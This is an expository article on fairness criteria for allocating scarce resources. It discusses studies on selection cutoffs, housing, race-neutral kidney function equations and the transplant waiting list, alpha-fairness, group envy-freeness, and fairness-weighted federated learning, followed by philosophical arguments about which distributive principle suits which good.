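The table compares the single cutoff with a baseline that enforces equalized odds. Selecting 25% of people at random would find about 25% of the positives.

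| Prediction (protected attribute) | Positives found, single cutoff | Gap between groups, single cutoff | Positives found, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (sex) | 70.2% | 25.4 points | 26.0% |
| Reoffending (race) | 40.9% | 31.7 points | 24.5% |
| Diabetes (age) | 43.5% | 0.9 points | 24.0% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that strict fairness under tight capacity often cancels out the predictor's information. This happened with their baseline, but it need not happen with other rules. At the clinic, equal opportunity reaches 10.67 ill patients, while a lottery among everyone reaches four. Their results on capacity are more persuasive. When they raised capacity from 10% to 40% of the population, the share of positives found rose from 25.5% to 68.2%, and the average gap between groups fell from 14.2 to 10.8 points.

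### Scarcity and relative inequality

When places are very scarce, a small difference between two groups' scores can produce a large difference in their chances. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, measure this by dividing one group's selection rate by the other's. In their model, risk follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the group averages differ by Δ. The score has a correlation of ρ with true risk, so the average scores differ by ρΔ. If t is the cutoff, then for high cutoffs the ratio of selection rates grows approximately in proportion to

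exp(t × ρ × Δ).

This happens because a normal curve falls by a larger factor with each step into its tail, which gives the group whose curve lies slightly further to the right a growing relative advantage. If Δ is 0.5 and the score is perfect, raising the cutoff by one standard deviation multiplies the ratio by about 1.65. If ρ is only 0.5, the same increase multiplies the ratio by about 1.28. A more accurate score therefore makes the ratio more sensitive to scarcity.

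Moon and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts which breast cancer patients will die of the disease within five years. They trained and evaluated it on 135,482 American cases, leaving race out of the inputs but keeping medical facts such as the stage and size of the tumour. On average, the model predicted higher risks for Black patients than for white patients, so Black patients would get priority for a scarce treatment.

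| Share of patients served | Black patients selected | White patients selected | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 83.1% | 73.9% | 1.12 | 9.2 points |
| 25% | 37.3% | 23.3% | 1.60 | 14.0 points |
| 5% | 8.8% | 4.5% | 1.96 | 4.3 points |

They found a similar pattern at a child welfare agency in Toronto, where a language model had scored 583 families from their case notes. When the agency could serve 5% of families, those in the inner city were nearly three times as likely to be selected as those further out. In both datasets, adding random noise to the scores reduced the ratio.

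Whether scarcity increases inequality depends on the measure. In the cancer data, cutting the share of patients served from 25% to 5% raises the ratio but shrinks the difference from 14.0 to 4.3 percentage points. Moon and colleagues defend the ratio because it shows how a system distributes chances when everyone's chance is small.

A high ratio is also not necessarily unfair. In the same records, 10.7% of Black patients and 5.5% of white patients died of breast cancer within five years, again a ratio of 1.96. Preprocessing that made the scores independent of race would bring the selection ratio to 1 at every capacity but would also hide this difference in need.

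Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies could expand supply, or group similar scores into bands and draw lots within each band. Deleting the clinic's group column has a similar effect to banding because it puts all 60 flagged people into one band.

### Equal predictions and unequal results

An allocator may want to equalise what the groups gain and not just how often it selects them, but when it decides, it has only predictions of those gains. Osei (2026), in *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, examined what happens to such a constraint once the true gains are known. Each person i receives a fraction zᵢ of a full share, and ŷᵢ is the predicted benefit of a full share. The allocator maximises the total predicted benefit within a budget, subject to the condition that

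average of ŷᵢzᵢ in group a = average of ŷᵢzᵢ in group b.

Osei calls this demographic parity, but it equalises benefit per member, so it is closer to the equal utilities that max-min fairness produces at the clinic.

Even a correct calculation can give the groups very unequal results if the predictions are wrong. If the clinic's model leaves out the group column, every flagged person has a predicted risk of 53%. Ten appointments for each group would then be expected to reach 5.33 ill patients in each, but they actually reach eight in A and four in B.

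Osei's main experiment used 2018 census data on Black and white people. A model predicted income without using race, and the budget covered 30% of the people. Income stood in for the benefit of being selected. Without the fairness constraint, the difference in true benefit per member averaged $19,112 in California and $16,357 in Texas. The constraint removed the whole difference in predicted benefit, so an auditor who had only the predictions would have found no difference. However, true differences of $6,577 in California and $5,846 in Texas remained, or 34% and 36% of the original gaps.

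The figure of about one third may not apply elsewhere, because no real programme gives priority to people for having high incomes, but the mechanism is more general. If the predicted benefits are equal, any remaining gap equals the difference in how much the model overestimates the benefits of the people selected in each group. Random errors roughly cancel out across the whole population, but not among the people selected, because a person whose benefit the model overestimates is more likely to be selected.

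This is also why a larger population does not solve the problem. In simulations with a fixed amount of prediction error, Osei increased the population from 500 to 8,000. The gap varied much less from run to run, but its average stayed about the same. Better predictions reduced the gap, and perfect predictions eliminated it.

### Housing and what happens afterwards

Even with accurate predictions, equal access to a resource may not lead to equal results. Jo and colleagues separate the two in their work on housing for homeless people in Los Angeles. *Statistical parity in allocation* is demographic parity in who gets housed, while *statistical parity in outcomes* requires that

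P(good outcome | group a) = P(good outcome | group b).

A good outcome might mean that a person does not return to homelessness within 24 months. A conditional version of parity in allocation requires that people with the same vulnerability score have equal chances of housing, regardless of their group.

A recommendation for housing does not guarantee a home. Caseworkers have described many cases in which a Black client had a recommendation but no landlord would accept them. Removing race from the vulnerability score would not prevent these rejections.

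Jo and colleagues prove that parity in allocation and parity in outcomes usually conflict. The idea is easiest to see for a policy that uses only the vulnerability score. A group's rate of good outcomes is then

rate without housing + sum over all scores of (chance of housing at that score × effect of housing at that score × share of the group with that score).

The policymaker controls only the chance of housing at each score. If one group starts far behind, there may be no set of chances that makes the two totals equal.

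For example, suppose two groups, each with 200 people, compete for 200 homes. Group A has 50 people with high vulnerability and 150 with low, and group B has the reverse. In both groups, 40% of highly vulnerable people and 80% of the others have a good outcome without housing, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Housing raises the rate of good outcomes by 30 percentage points for highly vulnerable people and 10 for the others.

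| Rule | Homes, A | Homes, B | Good outcomes, A | Good outcomes, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No housing | 0 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| Equal housing rates, most vulnerable first | 100 | 100 | 80% | 65% |
| Highest vulnerability scores | 50 | 150 | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Equal outcomes, using group membership | 25 | 175 | 73.75% | 73.75% |

Equal housing rates leave a gap of 15 points. Housing the most vulnerable people reduces the gap to five points, and no other rule based only on the score can do better, even with more homes. The additional homes would go to people with low vulnerability, most of whom are in A, so the gap would widen again.

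A rule that uses group membership can close the gap. Jo and colleagues prove that for any policy based on the score and all other features except group, some policy based on the score and group reduces disparities in outcomes at least as much. If housing everyone in each disadvantaged group would at least make up for its worse starting point, some policy based on the score and group equalises outcomes completely. The theorem doesn't hold the number of homes fixed, so a shortage can still prevent this.

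Features other than group membership can also help. When the score already accounts for vulnerability and for how much a person would benefit from housing, these features help only by partly revealing the group, as hair length did in the hiring simulation by Lipton and colleagues.

In the example, the rule with equal outcomes is also max-min fair if a group's utility is its rate of good outcomes. But it leaves 25 highly vulnerable people in A without homes while housing 25 people in B with low vulnerability. It also produces 295 good outcomes instead of 300. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that using group membership is usually prohibited. Under federal guidance, housing agencies should prioritize the most vulnerable people, which can produce unequal outcomes even if the scores are accurate.

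### Race and the kidney waiting list

American transplant hospitals have removed race from a calculation that affects who gets a scarce kidney. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. A low estimate, or eGFR, means poor function. From 1999, a widely used equation raised the result for Black patients. Candidates who are not yet on dialysis can start accruing waiting time, which gives them priority, when their eGFR is 20 or below. The adjustment could therefore raise a Black patient's eGFR from 19 to 22 and delay the start of their waiting time.

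From 27 July 2022, the national transplant network banned the use of race in equations that estimate kidney function. In the next six months, hospitals added 6,629 Black candidates to the waiting list, compared with 6,605 in the period before the ban, according to HRSA's *Six-month monitoring report for OPTN race-neutral eGFR calculations requirement now available*. The number of transplants for Black candidates also changed little.

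The ban also did not restore waiting time that candidates had already lost. Waiting time does not include race, but it still reflected the old equation, so it worked like a proxy for race. In January 2023, the network therefore ordered hospitals to search their records and correct waiting times. According to the national transplant registry (SRTR, 2024), a candidate qualifies if an old eGFR was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it. The hospital then backdates the waiting time to the date of that test. Poff's (2025) briefing to the network's board, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, lists race as the first criterion for a correction, so the network had to use the attribute to undo the effects of its earlier use.

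In the first year, 13,528 patients received corrections (Howell, 2024, *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*). The median correction was 1.7 years and the longest was 21 years. All 230 active kidney programmes confirmed that they had reviewed their lists, but old records were often missing. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 109 of 274 eligible patients at one hospital received a correction, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory documents.

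Official figures show that Black candidates' chances improved, but they do not isolate the cause. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares candidates listed in the year before the ban with those listed in the year after. The table gives their chance of receiving a deceased-donor kidney within a year of listing.

| Group | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
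| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% |

The chance rose by about as much for Asian candidates as for Black candidates, even though the old equation had not adjusted Asian patients' results. The year after the ban also overlaps with the start of the corrections.

A study by Khazanchi and colleagues gives better evidence about the corrections because it tested whether the trend changed when they began. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports that the study covered 181,314 candidates, of whom 21,119 received corrections by June 2025. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, with no significant change for other candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) adds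 that fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction, and that 7,484 of those who did had received a kidney.

A growing supply of kidneys made this easier. According to Li's figures, total kidney transplants rose from 49,296 in the two years before the ban to 54,621 in the two years after it. White patients' share fell from 42.6% to 40.0%, but 845 more of them received a kidney.

Whether Black patients now receive enough kidneys depends on what their share of transplants is compared with. In the two years after the ban, that share (30.2%) nearly equaled their share of new registrations (30.1%). But the Inquirer reports that Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure, and that transplant rates remained highest for white patients. Comparing only patients on the waiting list also leaves out people who need a kidney but are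 never listed.

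## Allocation criteria used in machine learning

A count of transplants does not measure how much each recipient gains, and neither do most machine-learning definitions of fairness. Researchers have used allocation criteria in machine learning as rules for selecting people, tests for comparing groups, and objectives for training models. These uses differ in how much they protect a group defined by race or sex.

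### Selecting the people who add most to welfare

Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, asked when an alpha-fair allocator would satisfy the parity criteria. Their allocator has m places, for example for job interviews or mortgages, and knows two numbers about each person i. The baseline bᵢ is the person's utility if rejected, and the benefit aᵢ is what selection would add. Selecting person i raises alpha-fair welfare by

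Δᵢ = [(aᵢ + bᵢ)^(1 − α) − bᵢ^(1 − α)] / (1 − α), or log(aᵢ + bᵢ) − log bᵢ when α = 1.

One person's Δ does not depend on who else gets a place, so the allocator maximises welfare by selecting the m people with the largest Δ.

Suppose two applicants, Cora and Dan, compete for one place. Selection would raise Cora's utility from 4 to 6 and Dan's from 1 to 2. If α is 0, only the size of the gain matters, and Cora gets the place. If α is 1, the ratio matters, and Dan gets it because his utility would double while Cora's would rise by half. The choice switches from Cora to Dan at an α of about 0.57. The formula does not include either applicant's race or sex.

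To study groups, Chen and colleagues assumed that everyone in a group has the same baseline, that the disadvantaged group's baseline is lower, and that benefits are spread evenly over a range. In their numerical examples, the disadvantaged group is a third of the population. The last two columns below give the selection rates that maximise total utility (α = 0) when there are places for 60% of people.

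| Scenario | Benefit, disadvantaged group | Benefit, everyone else | Selection rate at α = 0, disadvantaged group | Selection rate at α = 0, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interviews, which less often lead to a job for the disadvantaged group | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 31% | 75% |
| University places, which help some disadvantaged students more than anyone else | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 49% | 65% |
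| Mortgages, which harm borrowers who default and lose their homes | −0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 26% | 77% |

In the job interview example, the two groups have the same selection rate, 60%, when α is 0.833. The last person selected from the disadvantaged group then gains 0.52, compared with 0.9 for the last person selected from the rest, so parity reduces total utility. At this α, the disadvantaged group's lower baseline exactly offsets its smaller gain. Proportional fairness, which sets α to 1, selects the disadvantaged group at a higher rate than everyone else. Chen and colleagues found this in most of their examples and concluded that demographic parity often achieves only a modest degree of fairness.

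Parity requires a smaller α for university places, because total utility already includes the large benefits to some disadvantaged students. When there are places for only 25% of people, maximising total utility selects 33% of the disadvantaged group and 21% of everyone else.

Mortgages are different because a third of the disadvantaged group would be worse off with one. If the bank has to lend to 80% of people, parity means lending to 80% of each group, including some people whom the loan would harm. No value of α leads to this result, since an alpha-fair bank can make all its loans to people who would gain. As α rises, the disadvantaged group's selection rate approaches two thirds but never exceeds it.

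Chen and colleagues drew less favourable conclusions about the other parity criteria. They assumed that 50% of the disadvantaged group and 65% of everyone else are qualified, and that the allocator selects qualified people first within each group. If there are exactly enough places for the qualified people, the allocator can satisfy equal opportunity only by selecting all of them and nobody else, which is also the most accurate decision. If there are fewer places, equal opportunity generally corresponds to a smaller α than demographic parity does. Predictive parity then holds almost automatically, because nearly everyone selected is qualified. This assumes that the allocator can tell who is qualified, which the clinic in the earlier example could not.

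The result about proportional fairness depends on the difference in baselines. If both groups had the same baseline, the allocator would select the people with the largest benefits at every α, and the rates for job interviews would stay at 31% and 75%. The result also depends on the zero point of the utility scale. Alpha-fairness requires positive utilities, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding a constant to everyone's utility if necessary. Adding 10 to Cora's and Dan's utilities would give Cora the place under proportional fairness, because her utility would rise by 14% and Dan's by 9%. A threshold such as 0.833 therefore means little without a justification for the zero point.

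Giving everyone in a group the same baseline also makes group membership a proxy for disadvantage, so a poor member of the better-off group counts as well off. An allocator who measured each person's baseline could avoid this, but would then give priority to badly off people whatever their race. If biased records understate how much one group would benefit from selection, this rule will still select too few of its members.

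### Envy and equality between groups

Alpha-fairness is compatible with parity in some cases but not in others. *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions* (Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah) instead derives the parity criteria from envy-freeness and equitability.

Envy-freeness between individuals is too strict for loans. In the network example, flows could receive different amounts of capacity without envy because they needed different links. Loan applicants all want the same thing, so anyone the bank rejects will envy anyone it approves. To avoid envy, the bank must approve everyone or reject everyone. If it can use a lottery, it must give everyone the same chance of a loan, whether or not they are likely to repay. Equitability between individuals has the same effect if a loan is worth the same to everyone.

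Hossain and colleagues therefore compare averages. Let u(x, d) be person x's utility from decision d. Group a does not envy group b if

average of u(x, x's own decision) ≥ average of u(x, y's decision),

where x ranges over the members of a and y over the members of b. This is *group envy-freeness*. *Group equitability* requires that the average utility people get from their own decisions be the same in both groups.

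Suppose everyone gets a utility of 1 from a loan and 0 from a rejection. The left side of the inequality is then group a's selection rate, and the right side is group b's. If neither group envies the other, the two rates are equal, which is demographic parity. Group equitability gives the same result. With the same utilities, comparing only people who would repay gives equal opportunity, and adding a separate comparison among those who would default gives equalized odds.

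Hossain and colleagues also show that the criterion depends on the choice of utility. For example, if the utility reflects how much a loan matters financially to a person with a given level of wealth, the resulting criterion equalises the financial impact of wrongful refusals.

When utilities vary, group envy-freeness and group equitability can give different results. At the clinic, where only ill people gain from an appointment, group equitability requires giving 6.67 appointments to A and 13.33 to B, the same split as max-min fairness between the groups. Group envy-freeness allows giving A anywhere between 4 and 13.33 of the 20 appointments. If the members of B received A's decisions at random, each appointment would have a 20% chance of reaching an ill person. B's own appointments go to flagged people and have a 40% chance of reaching an ill person, so B envies A only if A has more than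 twice as many appointments as B. The clinic could therefore give A 13.33 appointments and see 13.33 ill patients in total, compared with 12 under demographic parity.

Averaging utility across a group can also hide envy within it. Suppose a website shows each of ten men and ten women an advertisement for either an engineering job or a nursing job. The men and three of the women value the engineering advertisement at 0.9 and the nursing one at 0.1. The other seven women have the opposite preferences. If the website shows engineering to every man and nursing to every woman, the women's average utility is 0.66, and it would be 0.34 if they saw what the men see. Neither group envies the other, even though three women would have preferred the engineering advertisement. Demographic parity would not allow this division.

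Group equitability doesn't allow this allocation either, because the men's average is 0.9 and the women's is 0.66. The website could make the averages equal by showing the engineering advertisement to the three women who want it, which would raise the women's average to 0.9. It could also level down by showing the nursing advertisement to three of the men, which would lower the men's average to 0.66. Both changes satisfy group equitability equally well.

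In simulations of targeted advertising, Hossain and colleagues found group envy-freeness much less restrictive than either group equitability or envy-freeness between individuals. They consider it better suited to practical use, but the example shows that its flexibility can disadvantage people whose preferences are unusual for their group.

Other researchers had defined one group as envying another if it would do better under the other group's model. A bank could exploit this definition by training one model for group a that rejects all its members, and another for group b that approves everyone in b but would reject anyone in a. Members of a would gain nothing from switching models, so they would count as free of envy. Hossain and colleagues avoid this loophole by comparing the decisions people actually received.

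Hossain and colleagues' framework lets the engineer choose any groups, including combinations such as young Black women. The number of training examples needed for a reliable result grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs of groups. However, the engineer needs to know people's utilities, which Hardt and colleagues did not need for their thresholds because they assumed that everyone wants the same decision. Hossain and colleagues prove that without information about preferences, adjusting a finished model can guarantee group equitability only by giving everyone an equal chance of every possible decision.

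### Giving more weight to devices with high losses

Li and colleagues took alpha-fairness into training itself. In federated learning, each device measures the shared model's *loss*, a number that is higher when the model predicts the device's data badly. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Their method, *q-Fair Federated Learning* (q-FFL), instead minimises

sum over all devices k of pₖ × Fₖ^(q + 1) / (q + 1),

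where Fₖ is device k's loss and pₖ is its weight, usually its share of the data. The slope of each term is pₖ × Fₖ^q, so a small change in a device's loss counts in proportion to that loss raised to the power q. With equal pₖ, a device with a loss of 0.4 counts twice as much as one with a loss of 0.2 if q is 1, and 32 times as much if q is 5. The weights change during training as the losses change.

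When q is 0, the method is ordinary training. A change that lowers the loss of 0.4 by 0.01 but raises the loss of 0.2 by 0.03 improves the objective only if 2^q is greater than 3, so q must be above about 1.6. As q grows, the largest loss dominates the sum, and in the limit the method minimises the loss of the worst-off device, which is max-min fairness. The parameter q therefore plays the same role as α.

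Li and colleagues compared q-FFL with ordinary training on four datasets, choosing a separate q for each. Each cell lists the result of ordinary training first, then that of q-FFL.

| Data | q | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst 10% of devices | Variance of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8% → 79.0% | 18.8% → 31.1% | 724 → 472 |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3% → 87.7% | 43.0% → 69.9% | 291 → 48 |
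| Sentiment of tweets | 1 | 65.1% → 66.5% | 15.9% → 23.0% | 697 → 509 |
| Text of Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1% → 52.1% | 39.7% → 42.1% | 82 → 54 |

In the reported experiments, q-FFL cut the variance of accuracy across devices by 45% on average, with about the same average accuracy. Much of this reduction comes from the vehicle data, where the variance fell by 84%, compared with 27% to 35% on the other datasets. Accuracy for the best-served 10% of devices fell from 95.7% to 94.0% on the vehicle data and from 72.9% to 69.0% on Shakespeare.

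A later comparison was less favourable to q-FFL. *FAIRVAR* (Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt, 2025) tested it on four image datasets, divided unevenly among 50 or 100 simulated devices, and found that its variance was usually close to that of ordinary training. One possible reason is that q-FFL penalises unequal losses only together with the average loss, so the engineer can't adjust the two separately. With q at 1 and equal weights, it minimises half the average squared loss, and the average squared loss equals the square of the average loss plus the variance of the losses.

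Their own method, FairGrad, adds an adjustable penalty for differences between the devices' gradients, which are the directions in which each device's data would change the model. On the most uneven division of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, the variance was 1.16 with ordinary training, 1.14 with q-FFL and 0.73 with FairGrad. FairGrad also had the highest accuracy of the three, at 92.2%. On the most uneven division of Tiny ImageNet, another dataset, none of the fairness methods had a lower variance than ordinary training.

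Kharaghani and colleagues also tested a method that directly targets the worst-off device. On CIFAR-100, again with the most uneven division, its variance was more than five times that of ordinary training, and its average accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary training. Training for max-min fairness does not guarantee equal results on new data.

*DFedReweighting* (2025) adapts the idea to networks without a central server, where devices exchange models with one another. When the data differed between devices, the variance under its method was 1% to 50% of that under competing methods, depending on the scenario, and its accuracy was the highest. The tests used small models and two simple image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes.

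Giving more weight to high losses can also waste effort on devices whose data are hard to predict. If a device's data are so noisy that no model could exceed 60% accuracy, its loss stays high and q-FFL keeps giving it extra weight. *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) instead aims to equalise loss gaps. A natural measure of a device's gap is its loss under the shared model minus the lowest loss it could achieve with its own model. Achievable equal opportunity makes a similar adjustment by leaving out patients whom the clinic could not have found.

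Other researchers have applied alpha-fairness to users that are not people or devices. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), the users are programs that learn to act together. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, Ban and Ji (2024) treat the tasks of a single model as the users. The shared resource is the direction in which each training step changes the model, and a task's utility is how fast that change reduces its loss. One of their experiments had 40 tasks, such as detecting smiles or wavy hair in photographs of celebrities. On average, their method performed 0.37% worse than models trained separately for each task, compared with 4.15% worse for a model that minimised the average loss. This fairness is between tasks, such as detecting wavy hair, and not necessarily between the people in the photographs.

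### When devices are equal and groups are not

Suppose ten hospitals train a shared diagnostic model, and each treats equal numbers of men and women. At every hospital, the model is right for 95% of the men and 65% of the women. Every hospital then has an accuracy of 80%, so the variance in accuracy across hospitals is zero. If their losses are also equal, q-FFL gives every hospital the same weight at any q, and the 30-point gap between men and women does not affect the weights.

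Comparing only the sexes can also hide differences between hospitals. If the accuracy is 90% for both sexes at five of the hospitals and 60% for both at the other five, men and women each have an average accuracy of 75%, although patients at half the hospitals get much worse predictions.

Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022) worked out when max-min fairness between devices also gives max-min fairness between demographic groups (*Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*). They assume that members of the same group have similar data on every device. An algorithm that reweights devices, such as hospitals, can then change only the overall mix of groups that the model learns from. If half of every hospital's patients are women, every weighting gives women half the total weight. If the share of women ranges from 40% to 60% across hospitals, the algorithm can give women any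 weight in that range, but it can't produce the fairest model for the two sexes if that model requires a weight of 70%.

The two goals are always compatible if each group has at least one hospital that treats only its members. In a similar arrangement, Li and colleagues divided census data between two "devices", one for people with doctorates and one for everyone else, so fairness between devices was also fairness between educational groups. With q-FFL, accuracy rose from 69.9% to as much as 74.4% for people with doctorates and fell from 83.3% to 82.4% for the rest.

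When devices hold data from a mix of demographic groups, protecting a group requires knowing who belongs to it. In the algorithm by Papadaki and colleagues, each hospital uses a separate weight for each demographic group, and the server adjusts these weights in favour of the group with the highest loss. Patients' records stay at the hospital, but the hospital must know each patient's group. *GLOCALFAIR* (2024) also argues that q-FFL and similar methods reduce differences between devices but do not address discrimination against demographic groups, and it proposes a method that does both.

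*Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning* (2021) warns that correcting disparities between groups on individual devices can also increase the differences in performance between devices, because the correction may reduce accuracy more on some devices than on others. Its method is therefore designed to control both.

Calling the device a "user" obscures this problem when the device represents an institution. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers and found that many do not specify whether they mean to protect institutions or individuals. A phone usually belongs to one person, who supplies the data and uses the model, but when a hospital supplies the data, its patients bear the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. Healthcare was the most common motivation for papers on equal performance across devices,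 yet only five of these papers tested their methods on data from a relevant field. Most used general benchmarks such as handwritten digits, which cannot show whether a model performs equally well for patients of different races or sexes.

### Combining a fair predictor with a fair allocation

Other work uses both kinds of fairness in one system. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, train a predictor of how much each person would benefit from a resource, and an alpha-fair rule then divides the resource according to the predictions. Training can account for prediction error, the difference in error between groups, and *regret*, the alpha-fair welfare lost by allocating according to predicted instead of true benefits.

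Their main test used records of 48,784 patients, 11.4% of them Black, and calculated benefit from chronic conditions and avoidable medical costs. The table shows results for their largest neural network with α = 2. With two groups, the disparity is half the difference between the two groups' average squared errors.

| Training objective | Regret | Disparity in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.139 | 21.2 |
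| Regret only | 0.129 | 71.0 |
| Regret and disparity | 0.129 | 27.2 |
| Regret and prediction error | 0.129 | 27.3 |

Training only for a fair allocation produced the most unequal predictions. Adding a penalty for disparity removed most of the difference without increasing regret, but adding ordinary prediction error worked just as well, so these results don't show that the predictor needed a separate fairness objective. Wang and Chen found better evidence for one in synthetic data with a large imbalance between groups. Adding prediction error reduced the disparity from 0.176 to 0.150, while adding the fairness penalty reduced it to 0.102, and regret hardly changed.

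Their allocation rule applies alpha-fairness first within each group and then between groups. When α is 1 or 2, the result is the same as applying alpha-fairness among individuals, no matter how they are grouped. In the experiment with patients, race could therefore affect who received care only through the predictions, benefits and costs. At other positive values of α, the grouping can change the allocation.

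## Which moral question each definition answers

Wang and Chen set separate fairness objectives for the predictor and the allocation rule in their system. Beigang (2022) argues in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* that predictions and allocations also raise separate moral questions, and that many of the field's paradoxes arose because researchers wanted to answer both with one formula.

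### Predictions and decisions

Beigang evaluates the predictor and the decision rule separately, because only a prediction can be accurate or inaccurate, and it benefits or burdens people only through the decisions based on it. *Predictive fairness* means that the predictor makes no systematic errors about a protected group. *Allocative fairness* means that the decision rule distributes a good according to the principle of justice that applies to that good.

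Two employers illustrate the difference. The first believes that women are incapable of hard work, but hires a woman because the only other applicant is far less qualified. The belief is biased, but it does not make the distribution of jobs unjust. The second employer correctly believes that new staff are more productive if a parent has worked at the company for a long time, and so prefers applicants with such a parent. Few non-Christian applicants have one, perhaps because many come from families of recent immigrants. This employer makes no mistake about anyone, but denies people jobs for a reason unrelated to their talent or effort.

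The remedy depends on whether the predictor or the decision rule has failed. Suppose a system uses only people's neighbourhoods to predict who will reoffend. In Beigang's data, half of the white people and half of the non-white people reoffend. Among those who do not, the average predicted risk is 20% for white people and 50% for non-white people. The remedy is to fix the predictor, because no change to the decision rule would correct these errors. Suppose instead that a university predicts applicants' success equally well whether or not they have dyslexia, and admits two of four applicants without it but only one of four with it. If dyslexia should not affect admission, the university has to change its decision rule, for instance by setting a different cutoff for dyslexic applicants, because better predictions won't help.

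Beigang uses this distinction to answer several objections to the group criteria. Hardt and colleagues rejected demographic parity partly because it rules out a perfect predictor. Beigang replies that parity makes sense only for decisions, so a bank could predict repayment perfectly and still have a duty to approve loans at equal rates across groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed that parity in pretrial release would lead to more violent crime and to the detention of more people who would have committed none. Beigang thinks this shows at most that parity is the wrong principle for detention.

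Another objection, from Gölz, Kahng and Procaccia, concerns equalized odds. If a student turns down a loan, the lender might have to withdraw offers from students in other groups to restore equal rates. Beigang answers that equalized odds should apply to the predictions, which do not change when a student turns down a loan. But the problem remains for anyone who wants good borrowers in each group to have the same chance of actually getting a loan.

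Beigang also considers two objections to his account. The first is that researchers were never looking for a complete definition of fairness, only for conditions that every fair system must meet. He replies that they would still need to know whether a condition applies to the predictor or to the decision rule. The second is that this distinction breaks down, because some philosophers evaluate beliefs with the mathematics of decision theory, and others think that collective decisions can be correct or incorrect. He replies that the two still differ, since forming a belief doesn't allocate anything, such as a loan, to anyone.

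The clinic with 20 appointments is a harder case for Beigang's account. Its test flags 5% of healthy people in group A and 30% in group B, so the obvious remedy is a better test for B. Until it has one, the clinic needs a decision rule, and Beigang assesses decision rules as if predictions were perfect. With perfect predictions, the clinic would know all 40 ill people, 20 in each group. Demographic parity, equal opportunity, max-min fairness and proportional fairness would then all give each group ten appointments. These rules lead to different allocations only because the clinic's information is imperfect, so assessing them as if it were perfect gives no reason to choose one over another.

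### Matching the principle to the good

Beigang leaves open which principle applies to which good. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) compare the main candidate principles in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, using the example of an employment agency with a limited number of places on a support programme. The last column of the table adds a related definition from the allocation or machine-learning literature.

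| Principle | Who should get a place | Related definition |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Whoever would make jobseekers' resources most equal | Equitability, Jain's index |
| Desert | Those who deserve it most, for example through past contributions | Equal opportunity, if the label records desert |
| Sufficiency | Those whose resources fall below a set minimum | A guaranteed minimum |
| Priority | Those who are worst off | Alpha-fairness, max-min fairness |
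| Equality of opportunity | Equally eligible jobseekers have an equal chance | Equal opportunity |

The choice between equality and sufficiency can determine how many people survive. Hertweck and colleagues cite an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only 40 units. If everyone received an equal share of four units, all ten would die. Sufficiency would save eight people by giving them five units each.

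According to the abstract by Kuppler and colleagues, metrics based on equality of opportunity suit only goods that people should receive because they deserve them. These metrics fail when goods should be allocated by equality, sufficiency or priority. The argument in the body of the paper is more complicated, and there the metric that suits desert is demographic parity. Kuppler and colleagues connect parity to *luck egalitarianism*, the view that inequalities are unjust if they result from luck rather than from choices people are responsible for. Nobody chooses their sex, so if sex has affected how deserving people appear, parity can prevent it from affecting what they receive.

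The same reasoning fails for goods that should go to those in need. Suppose discrimination makes women more likely than men to remain unemployed. Demographic parity would give women and men places on the programme at the same rate, even though women need more help. Women are not responsible for the discrimination, which is a reason to give them more support rather than ignore the difference.

Kuppler and colleagues object to equal opportunity and equalized odds for a different reason. They see these as rules for distributing prediction errors, and think nobody deserves or needs a wrong prediction more than anyone else. Yet equalized odds allows a higher error rate for people who will stay unemployed than for people who will find work, as long as each rate is the same for men and women.

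This objection is less persuasive when the decision allocates a scarce resource. At the clinic, equal opportunity compares ill people's chances of an appointment, and illness is a need. The criterion can therefore express need or desert, depending on the label. Its more serious limitation is that a yes-or-no label does not record how great the need is. A patient who might die and a patient with a mild illness have the same label, whereas the principle of priority would put the first patient ahead.

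A prediction alone does not determine who should benefit. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), a follow-up by Kuppler and colleagues, describes a university department that predicts researchers' future h-index, a measure based on how often others cite their work. The department could use these predictions to reward desert, by inviting the candidates with the highest predicted h-index to job interviews, or to meet need, by offering a support programme to the employees with the lowest.

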